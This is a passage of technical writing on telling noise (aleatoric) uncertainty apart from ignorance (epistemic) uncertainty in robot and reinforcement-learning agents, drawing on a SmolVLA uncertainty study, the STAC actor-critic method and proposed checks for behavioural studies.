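If a test never separates noise from ignorance, an estimate of noise can also be mistaken for an estimate of ignorance. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) warn that disagreement within an ensemble can follow noise more closely than the density of the data. They studied SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, on ten simulated household tasks. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the tasks matched their ranking by failure, averaged over policies before and after ten rounds of extra demonstrations.

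| Score | Rank correlation with failure |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.75 |
| Distance from the training data, one policy | 0.77 |
| Entropy of one policy's actions | 0.43 |
| Scarcity of demonstrations | 0.82 |

The entropy of one policy's actions mainly estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Yet before the extra demonstrations were added, when seven of the tasks had none, entropy ranked the tasks by scarcity of demonstrations with a correlation of 0.64, because the policy's actions varied more on tasks it had never seen. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, while that of the two-policy disagreement was 0.82. An agent that avoided high entropy as "noise" would have avoided unfamiliar tasks at first and then stopped doing so.

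Better performance is also weak evidence that a measure separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because a robot that refuses its most uncertain tasks will succeed more often whether it is detecting ignorance or chance. Keller and colleagues reduce this problem by handing uncertain cases to a supervisor policy trained on more demonstrations. The supervisor can make up for missing knowledge, but a handover brings no gain when bad luck affects both policies equally. On a scale from 0 for random handovers to 1 for perfect hindsight, handovers based on two-policy disagreement scored 0.48 and those based on action entropy scored 0.29.

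Within a single task, no score exceeded 0.11. Much of the variation in success was between runs from the same starting position, which left little for an estimate of ignorance to predict. When Keller and colleagues made situations unfamiliar, for example by rewording instructions or blacking out a camera, the disagreement score rose to 0.40 and the best distance-based score to 0.46. They did not make the robot's world more random, so the study does not show whether doing so would have changed these scores.

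### A noise penalty that corrects overestimates

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) uses an aleatoric estimate to counter overestimated action values, a problem usually handled with ensemble disagreement. In actor-critic learning, one network (the critic) estimates the value of actions and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high estimates. The actor therefore tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates, as offline agents do. The common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate, which penalises actions they disagree about.

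Özalp's method, STAC, uses a single critic that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the critic learns to predict

reward + γ × (μ − βσ)

where μ and σ describe the next state and action, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The actor also maximises μ − βσ. The standard deviation covers only one step of randomness, because the critic's target uses the average value of what follows.

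The comparison agent, ESTAC, had the same kind of critic but used the lower of two estimates instead of the noise penalty. STAC scored higher on eight of nine simulated control tasks. The setup gave STAC an advantage, because Özalp chose its β separately for each task by final performance and also gave it dropout to stabilise training. On the lunar landing task, STAC did best with β = 0, so the penalty contributed nothing there.

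Changing β alone gives clearer evidence. On the one-legged hopper, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increased the score from 1,132 to 3,364. Nothing in the hopper's world is random, so aversion to chance cannot explain the improvement. Özalp's explanation is that the actor keeps changing and exploiting new errors in the critic, which makes the critic's targets vary unpredictably. The critic records this variation as noise, but much of it is epistemic by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion, because it would disappear if learning settled down. Özalp's bound on overestimation depends only on how widely the critic's estimates spread, whatever the cause.

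The same penalty also changed behaviour in a world with real chance. A point had to reach a target past a circle where it risked a penalty of 10, and agents with a higher β went around the circle. Özalp trained only one agent per setting, as an illustration. A term labelled "aleatoric" can thus make an agent avoid bad luck in one world and correct its own errors in another. UA-DQN's first noise estimate was similarly ambiguous because it included ignorance. The name of a penalty does not establish which attitude an agent has, and two penalties amount to separate attitudes only if one responds to chance and the other to ignorance.

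### Checks for a behavioural study

A study of behaviour can test whether its measurements separate the two kinds of uncertainty by varying the data and the noise independently, as de Jong and colleagues did. If an agent learns from samples, adding noise while keeping the number of samples fixed also makes the agent less sure of the average, so the experimenter has to add data as well to keep its ignorance constant. Wimmer and colleagues expected added noise to raise epistemic uncertainty somewhat for a similar reason. De Jong and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to stay about the same, so part of the leakage they measured may be real ignorance. The table shows what accurate estimates would be for a commuting route.

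| Noise per trip | Trips recorded | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Only the aleatoric estimate should change between the first two rows, and only the epistemic estimate between the last two. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) offers a rough standard. It measures how much label noise contaminates an epistemic estimate, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means full entanglement, and treats values above 0.3 as substantial.

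The extra data must also bear on what the agent does not know. A Lavaland robot would learn nothing about lava from more maps of dirt and grass, so an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty about lava would be wrong if it fell as those maps accumulated. In one of Young's examples, the true epistemic uncertainty even rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 as the number of uninformative records grew from 2 to 32.

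De Jong and colleagues warn that separating the two kinds of uncertainty well across a whole dataset does not guarantee separating them well in each case, so the experimenter should check the estimates for the particular actions the agent is choosing between. Charpentier and colleagues set out requirements for both estimates during and after training. The requirements during training matter because an agent may settle on a policy while its estimates are still poor.

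The policies should be checked separately from the measurements. A penalty on chance should stop affecting the agent's behavior when the experimenter removes all chance from the environment, and a penalty on ignorance should stop affecting it when the agent has the true model. STAC's noise penalty would fail this check on the hopper.
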